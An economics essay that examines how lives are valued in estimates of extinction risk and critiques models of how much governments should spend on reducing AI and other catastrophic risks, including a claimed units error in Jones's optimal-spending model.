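In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner lowered the usual value of a life, where an analyst worried about large risks would raise it, because he thought it was far too high for very small risks. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a law-review article about attempts to stop a particle collider through the courts, sets out his calculation. Posner accepted that workers' pay implied a value of about $5 million per life. But he noted that a person might demand an infinite sum to face a 1-in-2 risk of death, and conjectured that she might demand nothing to face a tiny one. For a risk as small as that of a physics experiment destroying the Earth, he chose a value of $50,000 per life.

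Valuing each of the 6 billion people then alive at $50,000 gives $300 trillion. Posner doubled this as a "crude adjustment" for future lives to get his total of $600 trillion.

Posner used the figure to assess a collider on Long Island. He assumed a 1-in-10-million chance each year, over ten years, that it would end human life. After discounting the loss to $500 trillion, the expected damage was $500 million. The collider's other benefits exceeded the costs of building and running it by only $400 million, leaving a net loss of $100 million. Johnson replaced two of the guesses with others he considered equally reasonable, raising the yearly research benefit from $250 million to $350 million and lowering the value of a life to $35,000. These changes produced a net gain of $1.1 billion. His discounted loss of $180 trillion seems to leave out Posner's doubling, but including it would still leave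 a gain of about $950 million.

Johnson's main objection is that a life does not lose value as the risk to it shrinks. Someone who dies from eating a contaminated peach is just as dead whether the odds were one in three or one in a billion. If people demand disproportionately little money to accept tiny risks, he argues, they are being irrational, and cost-benefit analysis should keep that irrationality out of decisions. He restores the value of $5 million per life and gets $30 quadrillion for 6 billion people.

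Johnson has the better case on small risks. In the utility formula, the amount a person would pay shrinks in proportion to the risk, so the value per expected death settles at a constant instead of falling towards zero. Surveys do not support Posner either, because people who offer the same sum for a smaller reduction in risk place a higher value on each expected death. But Johnson's argument does not show that a life is worth $5 million. That number also comes from what people accept for small risks, and it would not hold for a risk of one in three.

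Posner's discount would be hard to justify in the running case, even on his own reasoning. A risk of 1 in 10,000 over ten years is 100 times the risk he assumed for the collider and well within the range that workers accept for extra pay. His value of $50,000 per life would reduce the American total from $340 billion to $1.7 billion.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) nevertheless use his figure in the *Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research that ranks scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems. They value human extinction at $543.5 trillion, the average of Posner's $600 trillion and the world's total wealth of $487 trillion. They say the $600 trillion comes from valuing a life at $50,000 and do not mention the doubling.

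The average combines two largely unrelated quantities. World wealth is the market value of property and financial assets, so it leaves out the value people place on being alive. The $600 trillion figure includes an allowance for future generations but is based on a world population more than 2 billion smaller than today's.

| Estimate | Value per life | Loss if everyone dies | Expected damage at 1 in 10,000 |
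|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | none stated for the average | $543.5 trillion | $54 billion |
| Posner | $50,000, then doubled | $600 trillion | $60 billion |
| Johnson | $5 million | $30 quadrillion | $3 trillion |
| Running case, everyone alive | $10 million | $82 quadrillion | $8.2 trillion |

The Playbook's extinction figure is about 150 times smaller than today's population multiplied by $10 million. The gap matters little for the Playbook's purpose, which is only to place scenarios on a scale from mild to severe, because extinction comes at the top either way. But the figure would mislead anyone who used it to set a tax or a budget. In the same list, a pandemic like COVID-19 is valued at $14.4 trillion, which makes extinction only 38 times worse, even though extinction would kill hundreds of times as many people.

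### Whether one huge death toll is worse than many small ones

Economists say someone has catastrophe aversion if they think a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing all 340 million Americans is worse than the certain death of 34,000.

Adding up what individuals would pay for their own safety cannot capture this preference. If the 34,000 victims are chosen at random, each American faces a 1-in-10,000 risk in both cases and would pay the same $1,000 to remove it. Martin and Pindyck's model is neutral in the same way because it makes social welfare proportional to the number of people alive, an assumption they call an important caveat. The model gives extra weight to large falls in consumption, because poorer people feel each further loss more, but not to large death tolls.

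A government that wanted to be averse to catastrophes could raise the number of deaths to some power a greater than 1 before comparing outcomes. If the certain loss of 34,000 people keeps its old value, the gamble becomes worse by this factor:

(1 ÷ probability)^(a − 1)

If the exponent a is 1.1, the gamble is 2.5 times as bad as before, and the American total rises from $340 billion to about $850 billion. If a is 1.5, the gamble is 100 times as bad as before, and the total is $34 trillion. So a modest-looking change in the exponent can affect the total more than the full range of official VSL values does.

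The exponent also has consequences that its supporters might not accept. Setting a to 1.5 implies that the government should let about 730,000 Americans die for certain rather than run a 1-in-10,000 risk of losing everyone. At 1.1, it should let about 79,000 die. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000, the disaster would not have happened anyway. Past disasters can't show which exponent is right for extinction.

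The two cases might also differ for more concrete reasons. A worker who accepts a dangerous job knows that her family would inherit her savings, which makes the prospect of dying somewhat less bad for her. In an extinction nobody inherits anything, so a VSL based on wages may be too low. On the other hand, extinction would leave nobody to mourn, whereas 34,000 separate deaths would leave hundreds of thousands of people in mourning. Neither effect seems likely to change the total a hundredfold.

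The largest difference is that a country that loses 34,000 people goes on having children, whereas the death of everyone would prevent all later generations. An analyst who values those generations separately should keep *a* at 1 to avoid the same double counting that a premium for dread can cause.

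## How much of national income to spend on reducing AI risk

In 2025 Jones built a model that combines the value of the lives at stake with the amount of risk that safety spending removes. His main conclusion, which he kept when the study became a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, is that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, by Gilson's figure. The model is simple enough to check by hand, and doing so reveals an inconsistency, because on Jones's own main assumptions the best amount to spend is zero.

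### The comparison with Covid

Covid killed 1.3 million Americans, a mortality rate that Jones puts at about 0.3 per cent. The United States also lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP, largely because people cut back economic activity to avoid infection. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so he suggests a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

The comparison with the pandemic shows that a rich country can give up several per cent of a year's output when lives are in danger, but it is little evidence of how much the country valued those lives. Nobody chose 4 per cent as a budget, and 1.3 million people died despite the sacrifice. The lost output prevented other deaths, but their number is uncertain. If it prevented a further 0.3 per cent of Americans from dying, each American gave up about $3,400 for that protection. That is $1.1 million per expected death prevented, a ninth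 of the $10 million that Jones uses. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death from AI would be worth a single payment of 13 per cent of one year's GDP. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount.

In a 2020 paper, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that society should have been willing to pay 28 per cent of GDP to avoid the deaths from Covid, which an early estimate put at 0.44 per cent of the population. That is about 64 years of GDP per person for each expected death, whereas Jones values a life at 180 years of consumption in his later AI study. Part of the gap is probably due to age, since Covid mainly killed old people and extinction would kill people of all ages.

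Two economists who discussed the study found other differences between Covid and AI. Lashkari points out in a set of conference slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, that Covid deaths were plain to see and the costs of fighting the pandemic were well defined. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what the money would pay for. Chevalier (2025) adds in *Existential AI risk* that people who stayed home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and governments could give the vaccines they bought to their own citizens first. A country that prevents human extinction protects every other country equally, so it has less reason to pay.

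Jones's second benchmark is the $100,000 that an American would pay to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or between 5 and 6 per cent of GDP per person. But the $100,000 is for removing the whole risk, so a programme that removes only part of it is worth less. In slides from August 2025, Jones says the calculation is incomplete until it includes how effective the spending is.

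### The choice between consumption and safety

To include effectiveness, Jones imagines a typical person who lives through one period of about ten years and then, if AI has not killed her, through the rest of her life. She has income y in the first period, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the remainder, c. She chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

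The first term, u(c), is her utility from consumption in the first period, with a gamma of 2. δ(x) is the probability of extinction at the end of the period, which falls as x rises. V is the utility of the rest of her life, and β discounts it by about 1 per cent a year.

She should keep spending until the last dollar costs her as much utility as it gains:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the utility of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the cut in risk that one more dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. If s is the share of income that she spends on safety, the same condition becomes:

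s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the probability of extinction falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Risk is the probability of extinction that remains at the chosen level of spending. The value of life is the utility of the rest of a person's life, converted into years of consumption.

Jones fills in the three factors with numbers that he considers low:

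0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones gets the 180 by dividing $10 million by yearly consumption per person, which was $56,000 in 2023. Dividing by GDP per person instead would give 118 and lower the result from 1.8 to 1.2 per cent. He calls the 0.01 plausible but gives no evidence for it. In a January 2025 draft, he wrote that spending at least 1.8 per cent of GDP was "likely optimal", but by March he had softened this to "could be optimal".

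### How much risk the money removes

For the full model, Jones needs to know how the risk changes at every level of spending. He assumes this formula:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ0 + φ × δ0 × e^(−αx)

With no spending, the probability of extinction is δ0, which he sets at 1 per cent. Spending can remove only a share of that risk, φ, which he sets at one half. The number α determines how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises.

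α is hard to judge intuitively, so Jones sets it by asking what would happen if society spent an entire year's GDP on safety. He assumes that this would eliminate half of the removable risk. The probability of extinction starts at 1 per cent, and no amount of spending can lower it below 0.5 per cent, so a year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 per cent and a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625 per cent.

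The formula is in one sense pessimistic about safety research. A year of US GDP is about $31 trillion, roughly a hundred times what American investors put into AI companies in 2025. But the formula is also optimistic, because it does not allow spending to fail completely or to make matters worse.

### The results that Jones reports

With these assumptions, Jones finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. He then changes one assumption at a time:

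| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk of extinction that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove four-fifths of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
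| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Life valued at $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Five years until the danger arrives | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Twenty years until the danger arrives | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counted | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Optimal spending is lower than in the baseline if money is much less effective, because it buys too little risk reduction, and also if money is much more effective, because a smaller budget then achieves most of the possible reduction. The baseline is far above the rough estimate of 1.8 per cent mainly because the full model uses an elasticity of 0.275 instead of 0.01.

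For the last row, Jones adds a future population the same size as today's and values each newborn twice as highly as a 40-year-old. He describes this as tripling the value of life, but an exact tripling would give about 27 per cent. The row's 29.5 per cent fits a slightly larger increase, from $7.5 million for a person who has aged ten years to $27.5 million for that person and a newborn together.

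Jones is unsure of his inputs, so he also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, the removable share from 0 to 100 per cent, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. The effectiveness of spending and the number of years also varied. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of them. The average rose to 18.4 per cent when he counted one future generation, and to 20.7 per cent when he allowed initial risks of up to 10 per cent.

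The 15.8 per cent figure comes from a single set of middling assumptions, while the 8.1 per cent figure is an average over millions of sets, many of which combine a low risk with ineffective spending. Jones mixes them up in his conclusion, where he lists the baseline assumptions but gives the result as "more than 8%". *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post about the study, gives its recommendation as 1 to 8 per cent of GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion. But the 1 per cent is a threshold that most runs exceed, and 8 per cent of GDP is about $2.5 trillion.

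### When the best budget is zero

If the first dollar of safety spending is not worth its cost, the person in the model should spend nothing. Setting x to zero in the condition for the best choice shows when this happens:

u′(y) > −δ′(0) × β × V

At zero spending, the risk falls at a rate of α × φ × δ0 per unit of spending. Jones substitutes that rate and simplifies to get this condition for spending nothing:

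ξ × T × WTP < 1

ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the number of years before the danger arrives. WTP is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, as a multiple of one year's GDP. Jones lowers the value of a 40-year-old's life to $7.5 million because she will have only 30 years left when the danger arrives. After discounting, that is about 120 years of consumption. Removing a 1 per cent risk is therefore worth 1.2 years of GDP, and removing half of that risk is worth 0.6. In the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile.

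Suppose money can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half. WTP falls from 0.6 to 0.12, the left side falls to 0.6, and the best budget is zero. Making the spending a fifth as effective gives the same result.

The running case's added risk of 1 in 10,000 is a hundred times smaller than Jones's baseline, so the left side would be only 0.03. By this test, Americans should spend nothing to remove a risk whose expected damage to them is $340 billion. This is because, in the formula, halving a tiny risk costs as much as halving a large one. But a developer who could remove the whole added risk by waiting three months, at a cost of $5 billion, should wait. The model is better suited to deciding the size of a general fund for safety research than to a decision about one AI system.

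### Ten years of spending counted as one

The condition for spending nothing should not include T. Spending a year's GDP eliminates half of the removable risk, whether society spends it in one year or over ten. Eliminating all of the removable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, so eliminating half is worth 0.3, less than a third of what society would spend.

Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and reduce her risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million per expected death, that reduction is worth $33,000. Jones calculates that she would pay $100,000 to remove the entire 1 per cent risk, so she would not pay $134,000 to remove a third of it.

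The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The formula for risk measures spending as a share of ten years' income, but the value of life, 180, is measured in single years' consumption. In ten-year units it would be 18. Combining them treats ten years of sacrifice as one year. The August slides repeat the baseline settings and simulation results, and neither Chevalier nor Lashkari mentions the problem. Lashkari restates the rough calculation in dollars as 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000 per person. Spread over ten years, that total is $100 a year, or 0.12 per cent of GDP instead of 1.8 per cent.

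Correcting the units in a ten-year model has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The table shows the results of solving the equation both ways, with everything else as in Jones's baseline:

| Initial risk of extinction | Equation as Jones uses it | With consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP per year | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |
| 1%, with one future generation counted | 29.5% | 5% |

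With consistent units, spending is worthwhile only when the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. A rough calculation suggests that more than four-fifths of the simulation runs would then give zero spending, instead of a third.

Even after the correction, people who accept the 5 per cent median from the survey of AI researchers would still want to spend 8.3 per cent of GDP on AI safety. At a risk of 1 per cent, large budgets still make sense if spending reduces risk more effectively than Jones assumes. If a tenth of a year's GDP, instead of a whole year's, lowered the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent, the best budget would be about 2 per cent of GDP a year. Jones could therefore be right that society should spend at least 1 per cent, but his baseline does not support that conclusion.

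### What the money would buy

The August slides end with a more modest claim, that spending a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. Over ten years that comes to $1 trillion, which at $10 million per life breaks even if it prevents 100,000 expected American deaths. That means lowering the probability of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1 per cent to 0.97 per cent. At the baseline effectiveness in Jones's model, $1 trillion would lower it by only about 0.01 percentage points. But a reduction of 0.03 percentage points doesn't seem far-fetched for a sum that could employ every AI safety researcher in the world many times over.

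Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Jones has no data on effectiveness, and past spending on AI safety can't provide any, because there is no record of extinctions that it prevented. His simulations assume that every level of effectiveness between 0 and 99 per cent is equally likely, so the average is bound to be near 50 per cent. They also give a risk below 0.1 per cent only a one in 20 chance, though some people who have thought about AI would put the risk there. The average of the best budgets across millions of runs is not quite what a government needs, since it must choose a single budget before it knows which run matches reality.

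Being willing to pay more to avoid a risk does not make ineffective spending worthwhile. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model a planner who weighs the growth AI could bring against the chance that it kills everyone. With gamma at 1, the planner would give up 70 per cent or more of yearly consumption to eliminate an immediate 10 per cent risk of extinction. With a higher gamma, the planner would either not build the technology or give up nearly all consumption to avoid the risk. These amounts apply only if paying removes the risk completely.

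Safety spending might also do harm. A reader who replied to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* observed that many people working to reduce AI risk accuse one another of increasing it, and feared that spending $100 billion a year would leave the world worse off than spending nothing. This could happen if, for instance, safety grants paid for research that also made AI systems more capable. In Jones's formula it can't happen, because more spending always lowers the risk. The formula also leaves out how quickly a field can grow. If the budget multiplied overnight, the money would have to go to people with little experience, or to computing power that they might not know how to use.

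Another reader noted that some charities save a life in a poor country for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less than $10 million. This gives donors a good reason to compare AI safety with malaria nets, but it matters less for Jones's question of how much Americans would pay for their own safety.

It may be impossible to separate safety spending from AI development. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing catastrophic risk would also affect how AI develops. A rule that requires six months of testing, for example, costs little in salaries but a lot in delayed products. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*. He argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from a superintelligent AI is to slow AI development dramatically, and he thinks this will not happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, the cost of safety is mostly lost growth, and a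 research budget is the wrong thing to calculate. But he overstates the case, because companies can test a model for dangerous abilities, restrict who may use it and guard it against theft without halting development, even if nobody knows how far these measures lower the risk of extinction.

Gans also doubts that a superintelligent AI would have a motive to kill people who find it useful. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes a related criticism of Jones for assuming that a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from its makers', will harm humans. Both objections concern the 1 per cent. If they persuaded someone to use 0.1 per cent instead, the best budget in the model would be zero with or without the correction.

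Lashkari raises two further points. People often dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. A government that shared this dislike might plan for the highest probability of catastrophe it considered credible, and would then spend more than one that used the average probability. But in the model society chooses its spending only once, whereas a real government learns as it goes. It could start with a smaller programme and expand it if the early work succeeded or the danger grew.

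### Who would pay

In the model, a single person makes every decision, so nobody can leave the cost to others. Chevalier asks what happens when separate governments decide, and uses spending on asteroid defense as a test. Like AI, an asteroid could cause extinction, and deflecting one would protect every country.

She estimates that the United States faced a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million from asteroids that could destroy all or much of it. She guesses that American programmes, which include a successful test deflection in 2022, have halved that risk. Over ten years, that reduces the risk by 12 in a million, or about 4,100 expected American deaths. She puts the cost at $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per life saved. The comparable figure in Jones's study is $7.5 million.

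Chevalier's estimate is too low because she counts an asteroid hit on any American city as killing the whole country. About two-fifths of the 2.4 in a million comes from smaller asteroids that would destroy a city. Without them, the cost per life is about $1.2 million. That is still far below official values, but, as with smoke detectors, a low cost need not mean that people place a low value on their lives. The cost shows how much they value their lives only if the government could have bought more protection at the same price and refused. Chevalier assumes it could have, and admits that her figure would rise if further protection cost more.

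The asteroid figures are more convincing as evidence about cooperation. By her estimate, Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. She expects cooperation to be weaker on AI, because countries that develop it quickly stand to profit. If the United States slowed its own companies to reduce the risk, other governments might take the chance to speed up. A dollar of American spending would then remove less risk than it does in Jones's model.

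Public support does not guarantee spending either. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60 per cent of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, and only 9 per cent thought NASA should not do it.

### What society spends now

Jones told Gilson that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Current spending is hard to measure, partly because companies don't clearly separate making a system safe from making it work. A tool that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous advice may also make the chatbot easier to sell.

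Total spending on AI sets an upper limit on what is now spent on AI safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. Jones's 1 per cent of GDP would exceed that, and even his smaller figure of $100 billion would equal about a third of it. The US government committed about $20.4 billion to AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. Even if all of it had gone to safety, the annual amount would be less than 0.01 per cent of today's GDP.

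The phrase "more than 3 OOMs" in the forum post's title means more than three orders of magnitude, or a factor of over 1,000. Measured against the post's lower figure of $290 billion, it implies that the world spends less than $290 million a year on safety alone. This is a loose estimate, but even if the true amount were ten times larger, it would be less than 1 per cent of what Jones recommends. Chevalier reports that the US government's budgets for 2026 cut spending on AI risk while keeping spending on asteroid defence.

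Lashkari cites an estimate that the United States spends 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP on preventing and limiting climate change. Spending Jones's 1 per cent on AI safety would fall within that range, although the damage from climate change is easier to predict and engineers know how to reduce emissions.

### What the public would pay

Jones calculates willingness to pay from the value of life that US agencies use. Asking people directly how much money they would give up to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe would be a useful check, but no survey of this kind appears to have been published.

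Existing polls measure support for government action at no cost to the respondent. In a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), a July poll of 1,000 adults, nearly 40 per cent chose a tax on AI companies and data centres that would pay a dividend to all Americans, making it the most popular of seven policies. Respondents would receive money under that policy rather than pay it.

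Some evidence also suggests that the prospect of extinction does not move people much. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. But these people may value survival highly and simply not believe the warnings. A survey on willingness to pay would have to separate disbelief from a low value on survival by stating the risk, for example by asking what a household would pay each year for a programme that lowers the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.97 per cent.

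## Testing a government programme by its costs and benefits

Jones's model calculates the ideal budget, but an official usually has to judge whether the benefits of one specific proposal exceed its costs. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this test to a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The programme aims to prevent a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They count only American lives. They also leave out the future generations who would never be born if humanity went extinct, because they think a policy based on the value of all future people would demand extreme sacrifices today.

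### The calculation line by line

The programme would pay for protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control measures, and research on AI safety and governance. The listed costs come to $319.6 billion over the decade, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion.

On the benefit side, they assume that the programme lowers the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe that kills 5 billion kills at least five-ninths of them. If Americans are as likely to die as anyone else, each American's risk falls by at least 0.055 percentage points. The rest is multiplication and discounting:

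0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 expected deaths prevented

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

The $7 million is the bottom of the U.S. Department of Transportation's range for 2021. The last line discounts the benefit at 7 per cent a year, the highest rate the White House asked agencies to use. It also assumes the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end of the decade.

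Some of the Americans the programme would save in 2035 were not yet born in 2025. Shulman and Thornley calculate that people already alive in 2025 would receive about 80 per cent of the life-years saved, a share worth $517 billion. The programme passes a cost-benefit test either way, with benefits of 1.6 times its cost when all Americans are counted and 1.3 times when only those alive in 2025 are counted.

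Shulman and Thornley chose these inputs to be hard on the programme. With the inputs they consider more reasonable, the ratio rises above 20:

| | Conservative inputs | Preferred inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Expected American deaths prevented | 181,500 | about 917,000 |
| Value per death | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% |
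| Discounted benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit divided by cost of $400 billion | 1.6 | 20 |

The larger cut in risk multiplies the benefit by five, the higher value per death by 1.7, and the lower discount rate by 1.5. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the cut in risk, which is the input with the least evidence.

Shulman and Thornley also apply a stricter test from health care, where American analysts often ask whether a treatment costs less than a set amount per year of healthy life. At $100,000 a year, the programme is worth $412 billion, just above its cost. At the older threshold of $50,000, it is worth $206 billion and fails as a whole, though they believe many of its parts would still pass. Both thresholds are far below the $726,000 that HHS uses for a healthy year of life when it assesses regulations.

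### How much of the package is for AI

Very little of the money goes to AI. Biological measures account for about $300 billion of the listed costs, while Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion each for nuclear and AI work.

They don't say how much each part contributes to the 0.1-point cut, so a good result for the whole package doesn't show that every part is worth funding. If the AI work produced half of the cut, the government would get $323 billion of benefits for $10 billion. The other half, also worth $323 billion, would barely cover the remaining $310 billion of listed costs.

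The biological measures can pass a cost-benefit test without any claim about a catastrophe that kills billions. By one estimate, Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics as bad as Covid have come about once a century, which suggests a 1 per cent chance each year. Lowering that chance to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. AI safety work has no comparable record of past disasters, so it needs a different test.

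One way to test it is to ask how much the AI work must achieve to pay for itself. On the conservative inputs, each 0.1 percentage points of risk is worth $646 billion, so the break-even cut is:

$10 billion ÷ $646 billion × 0.1 ≈ 0.0015 percentage points

That is about 1 in 65,000. If only Americans already alive count, the AI work must lower the risk by 0.0019 percentage points. With the preferred value per death and discount rate, 0.0006 percentage points is enough.

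In the running example, valuing each death at $7 million and discounting at 7 per cent for ten years reduces the expected damage to Americans from $340 billion to $121 billion. The benefits of a $10 billion programme would still exceed its cost if it removed a twelfth of the added risk.

### Whether the money would lower the risk that much

The calculation depends on the 0.1-point cut. Shulman and Thornley say their chapter doesn't have room for a full defence of this figure, and offer a thought experiment instead. They ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours in 2025. The worlds differ in whatever we are unsure about, and each possibility appears as often as the evidence suggests it should. If the next president has a 55 per cent chance of being a Democrat, a Democrat wins in 55 per cent of the worlds. Shulman and Thornley claim that the programme would prevent a global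 catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, which they call "a low bar".

The exercise makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence, because 1 in 1,000 worlds is another way of writing 0.1 percentage points. Comparing the cut with the risk that exists without the programme is more useful. Shulman and Thornley rely on the philosopher Toby Ord for that risk. He put the danger over the next hundred years at 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give 17 per cent for the century, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant.

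The risk of a catastrophe this decade is between 1.8 and 1.9 per cent, and the programme has to cut it by 0.1 percentage points. That seems achievable for $400 billion. The preferred figure of 0.5 percentage points is much harder to believe. More than half of the baseline risk comes from AI, which gets about 3 per cent of the money. Even if that $10 billion removed a tenth of the AI risk, the other measures would have to cut the combined risk from nuclear war and engineered pandemics nearly in half to reach 0.5 points. Shulman and Thornley note that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do.

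Breaking even is easier for the AI work. Ord's 10 per cent per century is about 1 per cent per decade, so an AI catastrophe happens in nearly 700 of every 65,000 worlds. Across those 65,000 worlds, the programme must prevent one more catastrophe than it causes. If the risk for the decade were 0.1 per cent, it would need to prevent a net one in about 70 catastrophes, which is still a modest demand.

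The baseline may be too high. Ord's figure for AI is the chance that humanity permanently loses its potential. That could happen while most people survive, but Shulman and Thornley treat every such outcome as killing at least 5 billion people. They also acknowledge that most of the danger from AI may be more than ten years away.

Jones's assumptions give a much less favourable answer. At the baseline effectiveness in his model, $10 billion lowers the probability of extinction by about 0.0001 percentage points, a fifteenth of the reduction needed to break even. But he bases that figure on what spending an entire year's GDP might achieve, which is a poor guide to the effect of the first $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the world spends less than $100 million a year in this field, so the easiest and most useful projects may still be unfunded.

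Other cost estimates can't settle the matter. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* puts the annual cost of lowering the probability of human extinction by 0.01 per cent between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost $40 billion a year and cut risk by an average of 0.01 percentage points a year. That falls within the range, but the range is so wide that almost any other proposal would too.

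The case for the AI work is stronger than the case for the whole package, because the work's benefits could exceed its costs even if it achieved far less than its supporters expect. The costs would exceed the benefits if the risk were tiny, the money had almost no effect, or safety spending made AI more dangerous.

### The same test in Britain

The result also depends on which country pays. A government that counts only its own citizens gets a benefit proportional to its population and to the value it puts on each death. The table applies the conservative test to the United States and the United Kingdom, using the British value of about $3.0 million per road death:

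| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 330 million | 69 million |
| Expected deaths prevented by a 0.1-point cut | 181,500 | about 38,000 |
| Value per death | $7 million | $3.0 million |
| Benefit, discounted at 7% | $646 billion | $58 billion |
| Benefit as a share of the $400 billion cost | 160% | 15% |
| Cut needed to justify $10 billion of AI work | 0.0015 percentage points | 0.017 percentage points |

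The package clearly fails the cost-benefit test in Britain. The 7 per cent discount rate is only a small part of the reason, since using the UK Treasury's traditional 3.5 per cent raises the benefit only to $81 billion. Combining that lower rate with the preferred cut of 0.5 percentage points raises the benefit to about $400 billion, but Britain then merely breaks even on assumptions that give the United States a twentyfold return.

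AI safety work could still pass a cost-benefit test. To justify its $10 billion cost, a British programme would need to cut the risk by about 1 in 5,800, eleven times the cut the United States needs. If the programme removed all of the running case's added risk, it would prevent 6,900 expected British deaths, worth $10.5 billion after discounting at 7 per cent, only just enough to cover the cost.

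Britain could share the cost of the package with other countries. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Under their conservative assumptions, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. If Britain and the United States split the $400 billion package in proportion to their benefits, Britain would pay about $33 billion and receive benefits worth $58 billion.

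As with asteroid defence, it is hard to get countries to pay their share. Small countries are especially tempted to let others pay, because their own contributions barely change the global risk. A cost-benefit test therefore supports cost-sharing agreements for countries like Britain, but gives them only a weak reason to act alone.

### Earlier estimates for asteroids and pandemics

Older studies of extinction risk mostly reported a cost per year of life saved. For example, Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, considered a $20 billion asteroid defence system that would halve the chance of an extinction-level impact over the next century. That chance is about 1 in 100 million a year, or 1 in a million for the century, so the system would lower it by 1 in 2 million.

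The benefit depends on how long humanity would otherwise survive. If that is another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, extinction would destroy 16 quadrillion life-years. Reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 2 million would save 8 billion of them in expectation, at a cost of $2.50 each, or $20 billion in total. That cost is plausible, since AI Impacts uses a similar figure for asteroid defence of $250 million a year, or $25 billion over a century.

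This result depends on counting future generations. If an analyst counts only the people alive when the asteroid hits, and assumes each would otherwise live 40 more years, the system saves 200,000 expected life-years at $100,000 each. That would be borderline for a world government using the health-care threshold. For the United States alone, the system would cost about $3 million per American life-year and fail the test.

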